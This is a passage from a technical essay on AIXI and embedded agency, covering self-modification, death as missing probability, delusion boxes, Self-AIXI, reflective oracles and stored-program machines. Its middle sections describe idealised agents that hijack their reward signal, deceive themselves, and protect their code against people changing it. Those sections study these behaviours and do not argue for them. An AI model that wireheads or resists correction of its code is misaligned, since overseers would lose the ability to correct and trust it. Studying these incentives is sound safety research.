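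The same construction handles the case where a hidden coin both overwrites an agent's program and sets the winning move. If the overwriting counts as part of the environment, AIXI wins whatever it outputs, so every fixed policy has the same value as the rewritten agent. But AIXI's outputs are no longer the robot's moves, since AIXI might output R while the robot plays L. We have restored the equivalence only by counting the successful choices as part of the environment.

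### Pressing the button

Consider a robot that earns 0.5 a step, with a discount factor of 0.9. A button, which works only once, pays 1 at the step when the robot presses it, in place of the usual 0.5. AIXI gives probability $w$ to an environment in which pressing it installs a program that earns nothing from the next step onwards. It gives the remaining probability to an environment in which pressing has no further effect. The two options are worth

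$$Q(\text{leave}) = \frac{0.5}{1-0.9} = 5,$$
$$Q(\text{press}) = 1 + 0.9\,\big[(1-w)\times 5 + w \times 0\big] = 5.5 - 4.5w.$$

AIXI presses only if $w$ is below 1/9, or about 11%. After pressing, its outputs make no difference in the harmful environment, so it doesn't have to compromise between the two environments. A planner that ignored overwriting would value pressing at 5.5 and always press. With a discount factor of 0.99, AIXI has more future income to lose, so the threshold falls to 1/99.

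AIXI can also have a reason to let another program take over. Suppose pressing a different button earns nothing at that step, but with probability $v$ installs a program that will earn 0.8 a step because its author had a map of the area. Pressing is then worth $0.9\,[5(1-v) + 8v] = 4.5 + 2.7v$, so AIXI presses if $v$ is above 5/27, or about 19%. The program is valuable only because its author knew something AIXI does not. If AIXI knew the program's text, it could output the same actions without giving up control.

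### What AIXI cannot find out in advance

The decision depends on $w$, and until the robot presses the button, AIXI has no direct evidence about it. The harmful and harmless environments give the same probability to every percept before that point. Updating therefore leaves the ratio of their weights where it started. If each environment corresponds to a single program, with lengths $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ and $\ell_{\text{safe}}$, that ratio is

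$$\frac{w}{1-w} = 2^{-(\ell_{\text{harm}} - \ell_{\text{safe}})}.$$

If the harmful program is three bits longer, the odds are 1 to 8, so $w$ is 1/9 and AIXI is indifferent. If it is two bits longer, $w$ is 1/5 and AIXI does not press the button. If it is four bits longer, $w$ is 1/17 and AIXI presses it. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, and a different choice can easily change them by more than these few bits.

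Indirect evidence may help. If AIXI has watched a hundred other robots press such buttons and fall idle, a program with one rule for all robots may be shorter than one that makes an exception for AIXI's own robot. But any program in which AIXI's outputs matter already has to treat that robot differently, because its movements come from outside the simulation, so the exception might add very little length.

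AIXI could learn more if the change were reversible. Suppose $w$ is 1/5, and a trial button gives no extra reward but installs the same program, if there is one, for a single step. An operator then restores AIXI with a full record of its percepts. With probability 0.2, AIXI loses 0.5 at the second step, an expected loss of $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.09$. With probability 0.8, it finds that the button with the extra reward is safe and gains an extra 0.5 at the third step, an expected gain of $0.8 \times 0.81 \times 0.5 = 0.324$, so the trial is worthwhile. Without the operator, AIXI could discover that the button is harmful only by permanently losing control, so it could not use the information.

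The construction also requires the successor to be computable. A version of AIXI that pursued different rewards would not be computable, so an environment in which it took over the robot would generally lie outside AIXI's class. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers. Programs in its class can therefore imitate it only for a while, and a longer imitation generally takes a longer program, which has a lower weight. An exact copy with the same memory and controls is an exception, because the environment can keep using AIXI's own outputs instead of simulating the copy.

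### Could AIXI learn that it has a body?

Critics and defenders of AIXI disagree about how much these limits matter. Critics point out that AIXItl loses the precommitment game if its output sets only the robot's next movement, and that letting the output overwrite the program instead would mean giving up the theorems about AIXItl. Some defenders blame the component that turns the output into movements, not AIXItl itself. Any physical AIXItl needs such a component, they argue, and a badly designed one could make any program perform badly.

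It is harder to say whether AIXI could learn that it depends on a physical machine. Critics claim that even a well-trained AIXI would not give up a penny to stop a cosmic ray from altering its code. It might notice that a certain computer's memory matches its own calculations, but it would still expect to make its usual choices after the memory changed. *The Problem with AIXI* lists "immortalism" as one sign that AIXI is Cartesian, and objects that its surroundings could affect a physical AIXItl in unseen and sometimes drastic ways.

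Defenders reply that AIXI's hypotheses include detailed simulations of a world with a robot in it. With a camera and a mirror, AIXI could find that its percepts match the light reaching one particular robot, and it would then give more weight to programs that simulate this robot because they predict well. People evidently learn that they have bodies, so if no computable method could learn this from the same evidence, human learning would have to be uncomputable, which the defenders find hard to believe.

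One defender gave up this argument after working out how such a simulation would use AIXI's outputs. At every step, the program puts AIXI's latest output on the simulated robot's output wire, even if a laser has cut the robot in half. The damage can change the percepts AIXI predicts, but not what it expects to do next.

This concession went further than it needed to, because it applies to only one of the ways in which a world program could determine the robot's movements:

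| Source of the robot's movements | Predictions after damage | Effect on AIXI's plans |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI's outputs at every step | Wrong | AIXI overlooks the damage to its program |
| A simulated computer at every step | Right if the simulation is accurate | None, because every output has the same value |
| AIXI's outputs until the damage, then the damaged computer | Right | AIXI weighs the damage against other losses and gains |

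The last row is the construction $\nu_q$, with the damaged program as $q$. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that AIXI cannot represent damage to its own program. Some of them accept that such hypotheses exist but doubt that AIXI would give them enough weight in time. The program for such a hypothesis has to specify the successor and the conditions for the switch, and it must have substantial weight before AIXI has observed any modification. The button example supports this doubt, since a few bits of program length decided whether AIXI pressed.

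Defenders suggest giving AIXI an initial tendency to preserve itself, or a guardian that keeps it out of danger until it has learned enough about its surroundings. They also observe that no agent can do well in every world with irreversible consequences, because pressing a button might ruin the agent forever in one world and be the only way to avoid ruin in another. Some critics agree, and add that AIXI should behave fairly sensibly in such worlds as long as they affect it only through its percepts. The two sides still disagree about AIXI's prior weights for worlds that can damage its program, and theorems about long-run learning do not settle this.

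### Missing probability as death

AIXI has another way to represent its own end. Some programs in its mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha).$$

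If no percept arrives, the policy has no new history to act on, and the interaction ends. On this interpretation, AIXI accounts for the possibility of its death, although its definition has no term for death.

Their Theorem 5 proves that dying in this sense has the same value as entering a state that gives reward 0 forever. If the button gives reward 1 and then kills the agent with probability $w$, the threshold value of $w$ for pressing is again 1/9. If death would come before the reward, pressing is worth only $5.5(1-w)$, and the threshold falls to 1/11.

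Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally changes no decisions, because it lowers the value of every policy equally. It can change decisions if the agent can die, because it lowers rewards only for the steps at which the agent is alive. Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its true environment, provided that some available action has a value other than 0. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

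Suppose we subtract 1 from every reward in the button example. Leaving the button alone is now worth $-0.5/(1-0.9) = -5$. If pressing may lead to death at the next step, it is worth $0 + 0.9(1-w)(-5) = -4.5(1-w)$. Pressing is therefore better for every $w$, and its value rises as death becomes more likely. If pressing instead risks a program that used to earn 0 a step, that program now earns $-1$ a step, and the threshold does not change.

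| What may happen after pressing | Original rewards | Every reward lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A program that earns nothing takes over | Press if $w < 1/9$ | Press if $w < 1/9$ |
| No more percepts arrive | Press if $w < 1/9$ | Press whatever $w$ is |

AIXI's attitude to the destruction of its robot could therefore depend on whether the world program goes on printing blank percepts afterwards or stops. Two programs that differ only in this way make the same predictions until the robot is destroyed, so no evidence AIXI sees beforehand could favour either.

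Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard. Once it became competent enough, an agent with such rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that designers would have to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

They also show that an agent which survives danger becomes more confident that there was none. Any risky world $\mu$ has a safe version $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, in which the percept probabilities keep their proportions but add up to one. Each time the agent survives a step with a death probability of $L$, the weight of $\mu$ relative to $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ is multiplied by $1-L$. If an agent starts with equal weights and survives fifty steps with a 10% risk at each, the odds on the risky world fall to $0.9^{50}$,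 or about 1 to 194. An agent in the risky world has only about a 1 in 194 chance of surviving that long, but if it does, it will be almost certain that it was never in danger.

If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the history it experiences, even when the true risk does not (Theorem 11). AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if one action is safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so its survival gives it no evidence about whether jumping would kill it.

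In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether missing probability should be interpreted as death. Programs that stop are in the mixture because no algorithm can identify and remove them all, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that stopping tends to coincide with the agent's death. They consider it just as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

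The interpretation can change which action is best. In an environment called "perilous", one action is safe and gives a reward of 1, while the other gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the dangerous one is worth 2/3. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one removes the danger, and always taking the dangerous action is then worth 2.

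An agent could also respond to ignorance by assuming the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst is a reward of 0 forever, so this agent makes the same choices as one that expects to die. But if we lower every reward by 1, the worst becomes $-1$ forever, so its choices stay the same and it has no reason to seek death.

### Environments that read and write the code

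Ring and Orseau give the environment more direct access to the agent. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the agent's code is stored in the environment, which can read and overwrite it. As in the model behind the Simpleton Gambit, an infinitely fast outside device runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program $c$ that will actually run. The agent values an action $a$ after history $h$ as

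$$v(h,a) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,d\,u(h') + v(h', c(h'))\,\big],$$

where $o$ is the observation, which includes $c$, $h'$ is the history after it, and $d$ is the weight of that step's utility. The next action is $c(h')$, so the agent takes into account whatever program the environment has returned. The environment returns only the text of a program. Because the outside device runs it, the successor can be as hard to compute as AIXI, which the construction $\nu_q$ did not allow.

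Ring and Orseau begin with a simpler danger, in which an agent can alter its own observations but nothing can change its code. They represent this with a "delusion box", a device that transforms observations on their way to the agent and which the agent can program. They then let the environment overwrite the code as well. The four kinds of agent respond differently:

| Agent | With a delusion box | With its code also at risk |
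|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Sets its reward to 1 | Protects its code so that the reward continues |
| Goal-seeking | Fakes the observations that count as success | May look for a safe place to fake them, or pursue the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Is torn between watching for danger and predicting perfectly |
| Knowledge-seeking | Does not use the box consistently | Protects its code but keeps investigating |

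The reward-seeking agent uses the box if its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is its expected reward without the box, and it may use the box at lower probabilities too. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3. The goal-seeking agent halves the weight of success with each step of delay. If it can fake success in two steps but needs five to achieve it, a probability of 1/8 is enough for it to use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, and it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from a sequence it has programmed itself.

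Ring and Orseau examine what happens when an agent's code is at risk by introducing a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. Such an agent may stop exploring. In one environment, an action deletes the agent's code for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment sufficiently likely, it never tries that action again, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

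Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent under certain conditions. The agent's code can only be replaced by a simpleton like the one in the gambit, which here also sets the box to output 0. The original agent can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 while still receiving information about the outside world. Its reward is then 1 exactly when its code is intact, so maximising reward is the same as protecting the code. This equivalence applies to an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour.

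The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because they can benefit from the box only by replacing their real observations, which blinds them to threats. The goal-seeking agent might hide, eliminate the threats or negotiate with its environment before deceiving itself. The prediction-seeking agent can live longer by learning about its surroundings, but it makes prediction errors while it learns, and these reduce its utility.

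Ring and Orseau present most of these results as statements with supporting arguments instead of theorems, and they assume that the agents have already explored enough to consider the box likely. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* nevertheless cites their paper for the claim that AIXI eventually hijacks its reward. The arguments make this plausible when AIXI has a reliable way to control its reward signal, but they don't show that it will find one in every environment.

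They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. But this is little evidence that such an agent would be useful or safe. It might run destructive experiments to learn as much as possible, and it too would try to stop people from changing its code.

The environment can replace the code of all these agents, but it cannot damage the outside device that runs it. Orseau and Ring remove this protection in their later work on space-time embedded intelligence, where the environment itself computes the agent. The environment's limits on time and space then apply to the agent as well.

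## Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts its percepts but not its own actions, so it can represent a takeover only as a world in which its outputs no longer have any effect. An agent that also predicts its own actions can treat a change to its program like any other event. It can expect the change and learn from experience how it acts afterwards.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct design is the joint AIXI of Wyeth and Hutter. Where AIXI has a mixture of environments, joint AIXI has a mixture $M$ of hypotheses about the whole history, actions included. To predict the next percept after a history $h$, the agent conditions on everything so far and on the action it is considering:

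$$M(e_t \mid h a_t) = \frac{M(h a_t e_t)}{M(h a_t)}.$$

This makes the agent's actions evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely after $h$. Under the first, the agent pulls lever A with probability 0.8, and A lights the lamp. Under the second, it pulls A with probability 0.2, and A does nothing. When the agent considers pulling A, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to $0.4/(0.4+0.1) = 0.8$, so the agent expects light with probability 0.8. AIXI does not treat its actions as evidence, so it would expect light with probability 0.5. Joint AIXI thus follows a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken.

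Wyeth and Hutter examine how Joint AIXI performs in a trivial environment, where every percept repeats the action. AIXI learns this environment easily. Its mixture gives the copying environment some weight $w$, so the probability it assigns to a run of correct percepts never falls below $w$. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem about sequence prediction to prove that, for some sequence of actions, the probability Joint AIXI assigns to such a run tends to zero (Theorem 7). At infinitely many steps, the probability it assigns to the next correct percept is below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, fifty such steps would reduce the probability of the whole run to at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

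Joint AIXI can fail here because a hypothesis must predict the actions as well as the percepts to keep its weight. A hypothesis that copies perfectly but treats the actions as coin tosses loses weight relative to any hypothesis that predicts the actions better, even one that gets some percepts wrong. An adversary who picks the actions can exploit this. The action sequence he needs is not computable, so no program in the mixture can predict it exactly.

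As in AIXI's mixture, some programs in $M$ stop printing. A small repair, called normalisation, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, if $M$ gives the correct copy a probability of 0.6, the wrong symbol 0.001 and no symbol 0.399, rescaling raises the correct copy to $0.6/0.601$, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised mixture eventually predicts every deterministic environment correctly, even if an adversary chooses the actions (Theorem 11). Joint AIXI's mistake in the copying environment is therefore to expect the printing to stop, rather than to expect the wrong symbol. It is an open problem whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

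Neither theorem describes how joint AIXI would behave. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and it may never produce the sequence that defeats it. Predicting percepts correctly does not guarantee that it will choose well or predict its own actions correctly. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so there is no guarantee that it can learn what it will do.

Joint AIXI is still a fixed agent in the ordinary sense. It uses predictions of its own actions only as evidence about the world, and when it plans, it maximises over every later action, as AIXI does. It therefore does not treat a rewrite of its program as changing which agent will choose its later actions. The model also does not cover recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly uses its abilities to improve them.

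### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, designed an agent that does plan with predictions of its own actions. Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures, $\xi$ over environments and $\zeta$ over policies it might turn out to be following. After each action it raises the weights of the policies that predicted the action well. It then chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha),$$

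the action that is best if $\zeta$ describes everything it will do afterwards. The agent optimises one step and predicts the rest. Practical systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program, do something similar when they train a network to imitate the results of their own search. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equalled it in two.

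The main theorem states that along the histories Self-AIXI produces, the expected difference between the best attainable value and its own value tends to zero. The proof has two steps:

1. If Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class that $\zeta$ covers, $\zeta$ learns to predict its actions. The best single action is then better than the predicted one by at most some small amount $\beta$.
2. If no single change of action gains more than $\beta$ on average, the predicted policy is within $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$ of the optimum. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about $18\beta$.

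The second step needs a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". The shortfall at a history is the optimal value minus the value of the predicted policy. The condition is that the average shortfall after the worst available action is at most $1+\alpha$ times the average shortfall after the action the agent takes, where $1+\alpha$ is less than $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first average can be at most 11% larger than the second. They conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases.

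*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) uses an example to argue that planning by predicting one's own actions can fail. An agent on an island would be better off on the next one and is an excellent swimmer, but it could also jump into the water and let itself sink. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.5 per step at home and would receive 0.8 per step on the other island, with a discount factor of 0.9. Once it is in the water, swimming is worth 8 and sinking is worth 0. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to swimming if it jumps. Staying is worth 5 and jumping is worth $0.9 \times 8p = 7.2p$, so the agent jumps only if $p$ is above about 0.69.

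If $p$ is 0.5, the agent stays at home. Policies that differ only in what they do in the water make the same predictions on land, so $p$ never changes. The prediction is wrong, because the agent's rule would have it swim once it was in the water. AIXI would jump immediately because it assumes it will swim.

The shortfall is $7.2 - 5 = 2.2$ on land and $8 - 4 = 4$ in the water, which is 82% larger. With these payoffs, the condition fails exactly when the agent refuses to jump. This supports Wyeth's complaint that the condition essentially assumes the theorem's conclusion.

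Self-AIXI has a fixed policy, since $\pi_S$ is a single function of the history. Only its beliefs about itself change, much as the table of action values changes in Q-learning. Each action it chooses is, by its own estimate, at least as good as the one it predicted, and it then learns to predict the better action. In a sense the agent steadily improves, but it never rewrites anything, and the theory ignores how much computation this takes.

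### Reflective oracles

Self-AIXI's theorem requires a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own policy, and Catt and colleagues do not provide one. AIXI has the same difficulty with its class of environments. Enlarging the class does not solve the problem by itself, because an optimal agent for the larger class may also be too hard to compute to belong to it. This difficulty reflects an old obstacle to self-prediction, which is that a program able to calculate its next action in advance could be written to do the opposite, making the calculation wrong.

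A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random. It answers questions of the form "Does machine $T$, given input $x$, output $\alpha$ with a probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ may itself consult the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires that there be a number $q_\alpha$ for each possible output $\alpha$. These numbers must add up to 1, and each $q_\alpha$ must be at least the probability that $T$ outputs $\alpha$. The oracle answers yes if $p < q_\alpha$ and no if $p > q_\alpha$. If $p = q_\alpha$, it may answer at random.

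A machine might ask an oracle whether it is more than 70% likely to pull lever A, then pull B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would never pull A, and if it always answered no, the machine would always pull A, so either answer would be false. The only consistent possibility is that the oracle answers yes 30% of the time, so the machine pulls A with probability $q_A = 0.7$.

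If a machine sometimes runs forever without producing an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to some output, which removes the shortfall that AIXI might interpret as death. The oracle also handles ties, which are one of the obstacles to computing AIXI. To compare actions $a$ and $b$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, an agent can construct a machine that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12(1 + Q(a) - Q(b))$ and ask the oracle whether this probability exceeds $\tfrac12$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer randomly, but either action is then equally good.

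Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a reflective oracle to define reflective AIXI, which is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so an anytime algorithm can approximate the whole agent. Wyeth and Hutter consider this better than any result shown for AIXI.

Reflective AIXI can also consider a takeover by an equally powerful agent with different rewards, a possibility that AIXI's class generally excludes. With the oracle, reflective AIXI's class includes both the successor and the world it acts in, so reflective AIXI can weigh this risk as AIXI weighs the risk of a computable successor.

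The same property lets these agents reason about one another. Wyeth and colleagues prove that limit-computable agents can learn to respond almost optimally to each other in any computable game, even if they don't initially know that the others exist. They also show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle include Self-AIXI's own, so these policies form the missing class. They do not prove the off-policy condition, and they note that nobody has shown it for any combination of policies and environments.

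Different reflective oracles can lead to different behaviour, and the results about games assume that all players consult the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real agents, but more sensible for a single agent that predicts itself.

Reflective AIXI follows a fixed rule except when it chooses randomly between equally good actions, and a fixed policy can include those random choices. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the agent treats recursive self-improvement, because it has unlimited computing power. With no limit on computation, the agent gains nothing from a faster program.

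### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a multi-agent theory around self-prediction. Their embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent and everything around it, including how the agent and any others learn. The agent predicts both its actions and its percepts, and chooses its actions by planning or by learning to imitate its own plans.

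Because a universe covers both sides, an agent's choice can be evidence about other agents. Suppose two agents play a game once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. With probability $w$ the other player is a copy that will make the same choice. Otherwise it cooperates half the time, whatever the first agent does. If neither possibility makes the agent's own choice more likely, then

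$$\text{cooperating is worth } 2w + 1\,(1-w) = 1 + w,$$
$$\text{defecting is worth } 1w + 2\,(1-w) = 2 - w.$$

The agent cooperates if $w$ is above 1/2. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own always defects, since defecting gains 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does.

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium that allow for such correlations. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are best responses given how similar the agents actually are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth.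 These equilibria are subjective because an agent can remain wrong about what would follow from an action it never takes, as the agent on the island does.

To meet the condition, they construct a universal version that uses reflective oracles. Its hypotheses include all computable universes, and simpler universes get more weight. The description of a universe with two copies of an agent needs to include the agent's program only once, so it is shorter than the description of a universe with two unrelated programs of the same length. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. How much cooperation follows depends on the strength of that link, and in the example a $w$ of 0.4 is not enough.

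In this framework, "fixed agent" refers to the rule that turns beliefs into actions. The agent can be uncertain about what it will do and how it will learn, so a universe can include a later change in its behaviour. But the convergence theorem concerns agents that predict one another, and it does not show that an agent would choose good improvements to itself. The universal agents are again idealised.

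### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth combines a joint mixture with a reflective oracle and plans only one step ahead. He calls the result self-reflective AIXI.

| Agent | What it predicts | Which actions it optimises | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | All later ones | No |
| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | All later ones | No |
| Self-AIXI | Actions and percepts separately | The next one | Not in the original |
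| Reflective AIXI | Percepts | All later ones | Yes |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Actions and percepts together | The next one | Yes |

With the oracle, the choice between joint and separate beliefs matters much less than it does for joint AIXI. The probabilities that the two kinds of belief assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor (Wyeth's Observation 1). An agent that starts with separate beliefs can therefore approximately learn that the world affects its actions directly, and an agent that starts with joint beliefs can learn that the world doesn't.

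Planning one step ahead helps when something interferes with the agent's actions. For example, a robot cleaning up after a nuclear accident might have to decide whether to enter a room where radiation can flip bits in its computer. It gets a reward of 0.3 for each step outside. Entering the room gives no reward at first, and at the next step the robot gets 1 if it acts as intended and 0 if radiation corrupts its action. Either way, it is then outside again. Two steps outside are worth $0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.57$, while entering is worth $0.9p$, where $p$ is the probability that the robot will act as intended. If it has malfunctioned on six visits out of ten, self-reflective AIXI estimates $p$ at about 0.4, so it values entering at 0.36 and stays outside.

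Wyeth argues that AIXI would keep going in, planning each time to behave properly. Whether it keeps going in depends on which actions its history records. If the history contains the outputs AIXI chose, AIXI can learn that the failures are part of the environment. If it contains the robot's actual movements, AIXI mistakes the malfunctions for its own past choices, values entering at 0.9 and goes in again. Wyeth and Hutter have proposed a "hardened" AIXI that avoids this mistake by recalculating what it must have chosen at each step.

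Self-doubt helps the robot, but the same kind of doubt keeps the agent on its island. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it follows its own rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions that it never takes under its rule, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

The island example shows the problem. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it follows its own rule, and the rule is to stay. That hypothesis gives jumping probability zero, so when the agent asks what would happen if it jumped, it has to rule the hypothesis out and rely on the remaining 0.1% of its belief. If that remainder predicts sinking, the agent stays, as it expected to.

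An agent that did not treat the action it is considering as evidence about itself would avoid this problem, because it would still expect to follow its rule in the water and swim. But if it never treated its own choice as evidence, it would also lose its reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. Wyeth leaves open what happens if the agent reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its decisions. Its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so it never divides by zero, but its beliefs about the actions it rejects could be very poor.

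For self-reflective AIXI, "fixed agent" can mean either the rule $\pi_S$, which never changes, or the process that produces the actions, which also includes the radiation. The agent can have correct beliefs about this process and still control only part of it. In principle, it can also predict that a modification will make it act better.

However, it has no reason to seek a more efficient program. Wyeth considered a version of AIXI that would send a few bits of advice to a reasoner with limited resources, but concluded that AIXI's computing power leaves little of interest to say about such limits. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, a 2026 post about a safety laboratory devoted to AIXI, still lists as an open question how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

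### An agent on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring go furthest in their theory of space-time embedded intelligence, which drops the separate agent, its actions and percepts, and the outside device that runs its program. We can picture the world as a machine with several tapes, one of which initially holds the agent's program. The machine reads and writes this tape like any other.

Let $c_t$ be the contents of the tape at step $t$, $u$ the utility of the tape's history and $d_t$ the weight of step $t$. The value of a history is then

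$$V(c_{1:t}) = \sum_{c_{t+1}} \rho(c_{t+1} \mid c_{1:t})\,\big[\,d_{t+1}\,u(c_{1:t+1}) + V(c_{1:t+1})\,\big],$$

where $\rho$ describes how the world behaves. The best agent is the initial content $c_1$, of at most $l$ bits, with the highest value. AIXI's formula alternates between choosing and averaging, but here there is one choice at the start and only averaging afterwards. As Orseau and Ring put it, only those who write the initial program exercise genuine choice, and they are part of the world too.

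Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. Suppose a passive program keeps it alive with probability 0.9 at each step, for an expected life of 9 steps. Another program spends five steps rebuilding the surrounding cells into a shield, with a survival probability of only 0.8 at each of these steps and 0.98 from then on. Its expected life is

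$$\sum_{t=1}^{5} 0.8^t + 0.8^5 \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 0.98^t \approx 2.7 + 16.1 = 18.8,$$

so the second program is better, even if nothing of its original square remains apart from the heart.

Here "fixed agent" no longer has a clear meaning. The initial bits and $\rho$ are fixed, but $\rho$ is the rule of the whole world, like the unchanging rule that Ashby found by enlarging the system. After the first step, the agent's boundary may blur and its core may move away from the original cells. Without a boundary there is no separate list of world actions, so we cannot define a fixed counterpart until we decide which cells count as actions and which as percepts.

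The theory does cover recursive self-improvement. The world determines how much the agent can compute, so a faster program can accomplish more in the same time, and an agent may even improve the hardware it runs on. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine, as currently defined, cannot predict or control such effects.

But the equation only scores initial programs and does not describe how an agent should judge a rewrite. Orseau and Ring avoid the problem of self-reference by selecting whichever program scores best, regardless of how it handles that problem. An agent that has to reason about its later versions cannot avoid the problem this way, and MIRI's *New paper* (2014) warns that naive reasoning may let such an agent put off an important task forever.

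Wyeth and Hutter accept that this theory seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they think it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring themselves say that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$. In the shield example, a small change in $\rho$ can change which program is better. If the finished shield kept the heart alive with probability 0.95 instead of 0.98, the expected life would fall to about 8.9 steps, less than the passive program achieves.

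## The time and memory a fixed agent needs to imitate a changing one

An agent whose computation runs inside its own world can lose by deciding too slowly, even if its decision would have been correct. The theorem about fixed counterparts doesn't account for computing time or memory, so it holds even if the counterpart needs a year for a move that the self-modifying agent makes in a second. Computer scientists studied these requirements in the 1960s and 1970s, when they compared machines with a fixed program to machines that can overwrite their own program.

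### Fixed programs and stored programs

Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, studied two idealised computers. Both have an unlimited row of numbered registers that can each hold an integer of any size. The random access machine (RAM) keeps its program apart from the registers, so the program never changes. The random access stored-program machine (RASP) keeps its program in the registers, so the program can overwrite its own instructions.

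The RAM has one ability that the RASP lacks. It can carry out an instruction such as "copy register 5 into the register whose number is in register 3", which programmers call indirect addressing. A RASP instruction always names a particular register, so a RASP program has to rewrite itself to reach an unlimited number of them. It can copy register 5 in the same way with six instructions:

1. Load the number of the register where the data begin.
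2. Add the contents of register 3.
3. Write the result into instruction 6, as the address it refers to.
4. Load 0.
5. Add the contents of register 5.
6. Store the sum at the address that instruction 3 has just written here.

A RASP can imitate any RAM instruction with at most six of its own. To imitate a RASP, a RAM runs an interpreter that holds the RASP's program and data in an array and carries out the instructions one by one, each in time proportional to the time the RASP would take. Cook and Reckhow conclude that, for any time limit $T(n) \geq n$ on inputs of length $n$, a RAM can recognise a set of strings in time $O(T(n))$ (at most some constant times $T(n)$) if and only if a RASP can.

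This result depends on indirect addressing. *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages* (Elgot and Robinson, 1982; first published in 1964) considers programs whose instructions are "finitely determined", meaning roughly that each involves only a limited set of registers. It proves that such programs can do strictly more if they can change the addresses in their own instructions. Without either that ability or indirect addressing, a finite program can use only a finite number of registers.

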